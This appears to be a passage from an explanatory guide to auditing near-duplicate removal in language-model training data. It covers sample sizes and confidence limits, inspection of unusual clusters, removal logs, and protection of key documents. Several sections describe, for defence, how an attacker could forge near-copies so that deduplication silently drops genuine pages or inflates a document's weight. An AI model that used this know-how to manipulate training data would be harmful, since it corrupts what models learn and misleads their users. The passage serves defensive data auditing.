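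The test should also include ordinary duplicates, because a pipeline that misses many of them is unlikely to stop deliberate evasion. *LSHBloom* uses test sets made from different extractions of the same scientific article, some from the web page and some from the PDF, along with randomly shortened versions. With the best settings the researchers found, MinHash caught between 70% and 90% of these duplicates.

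### Sampling removed documents

The second step is to draw a random sample of removed documents and compare each one with the document the program kept in its place. Because clusters can form through chains of matches, the two may have little in common.

Reviewers need a written rule for what counts as a duplicate. Nguyen and colleagues counted two versions of a page with different redactions as near-duplicates, but two records on the same form as distinct.

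Suppose a reviewer checks 300 removals and finds no false matches. If the true false-match rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and lower for higher rates. The builder can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no false matches, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

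| Removals checked, with no false match | Upper limit on the false-match rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false match in a sample of 300 raises the upper limit on the false-match rate to about 1.6%. Even if the sample contains none, many documents could still be wrongly removed, since 1% of a billion removals is 10 million documents.

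Published audits have used smaller samples. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a paper on a collection of digitised books from Harvard Library, reports 97% accuracy in a review of 100 random groups of near-duplicates. If three groups were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%.

A clean result also applies only to the kind of match the auditor sampled. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, checked a program's merges of aviation accident records from different databases. A random sample of 60 automatic merges contained no errors, but a sample of 30 from a category where mistakes seemed likely contained four. One of the four had merged two wartime crashes of the same aircraft type on the same day, one in Indiana and the other in Burma. All the audited pairs came from a single matching method that was not the main one, and the main method's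 error rate remains unknown.

A builder should therefore take a separate sample of 300 removals for each way the pipeline can remove a document. Suppose 1% of a pipeline's removals skipped verification, as some did in Beam's, and 10% of those were false matches. A general sample of 300 removals would include about three unverified ones, with a 73% chance that all three were correct. A sample of 300 unverified removals would contain about 30 false matches.

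To estimate the overall error rate from such samples, the builder weights each group by its share of all removals. Reflection used a similar method to test its detector for repetitive text in scanned documents. It oversampled pages likely to contain repetitive text, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### Inspecting unusual clusters

Random samples rarely include the few clusters where an attack would be most visible, so the third step is to look for unusual clusters. The program can compute the similarity between each removed document and the one it kept, then list the clusters with the lowest values. A low value may mean that a crafted page has linked unrelated documents, although ordinary boilerplate can also link them.

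Cluster size is another useful signal. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a later version of the Harvard collection, reports 85 clusters of 1,000 or more duplicate paragraphs, few enough for a person to inspect. The team also looked at 24 books in which at least 98% of the paragraphs had duplicates and found reprints, new editions and repeated copies.

A sudden rise in near-duplicates can reveal someone inflating a document's popularity or planting near-copies, but builders need a suitable baseline to compare it with. When Yang and colleagues ran 100 releases of web data through PUFFER, the share of documents it removed rose from about 2% in the first release to about 40% in the last. The share rose because each release was compared with more earlier data, while duplication within each release stayed roughly constant. An alarm based on total removals would have gone off without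 any attack. A better alarm would track growth within individual clusters and count how many new websites account for it.

PUFFER forms no clusters, so its users would have to count how many documents each stored band key has removed. A key that suddenly matches thousands of pages from unrelated websites is worth inspecting.

### Logging removals so that they can be reversed

Auditors can only do these checks if the program keeps a record of what it removed. For each removal, the log should contain:

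- the removed document's ID and the location of its text
- the ID of the document kept instead
- the band or passage that matched, and the measured similarity
- the reason the program preferred the kept document
- the version of the settings and hash functions

A log of a billion removals would take 200 gigabytes at 200 bytes per entry. The builder also has to keep the removed text, which takes far more space but can go in cheap storage. The log should stay private because it would help attackers learn which of their pages matched.

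If an auditor finds a forged page, the builder can use the log to find every document removed because of it. The builder then needs to deduplicate those documents again, since some may also duplicate other documents in the dataset. Without a log, deleting the forged page does not restore the documents removed because of it, just as withdrawing a dataset from PUFFER does not.

Some builders avoid the problem by not deleting anything. *Institutional Books 1.0* lists 41,366 likely duplicate volumes but keeps them in the collection, so each user can decide whether to leave them out. Reflection assembled all of Beam's training data before training began and recorded which document each stretch of tokens came from. A builder with such a record can check whether a restored or suspicious document reached the model.

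### Protecting individual documents

An attack on one document would almost certainly escape a random audit. If one removal in a billion is malicious, a sample of 300 has a 3 in 10 million chance of including it. Reviewers would have to check 950 million removals to have a 95% chance of finding it.

A program, however, can check every removal by comparing the removed document with the one kept in its place. This takes only one comparison per removal, and a forged match stands out because the two texts have so little in common. A builder who skipped verification during deduplication can still run this check before training starts.

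Altered copies and templated notices would pass the check, so important documents need extra protection. The builder can list them, favouring information that appears on only one or two pages, such as product recalls, court decisions, technical documentation and local news in small languages. After each run, a program looks for every listed document in the finished dataset. If one is missing, the builder can check the log to see whether deduplication removed it and which document was kept instead. The builder can also require a person to approve any removal from these sources.

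The program should then compare the surviving version with the original word by word. This would immediately show the altered figure in the earlier article example. Differences in numbers, names and links between versions from different websites are the most important to review. An attacker may choose a document that nobody thought to list, so the same comparison is worth running on a random sample of other removals, though most differences will be harmless corrections and updated dates.
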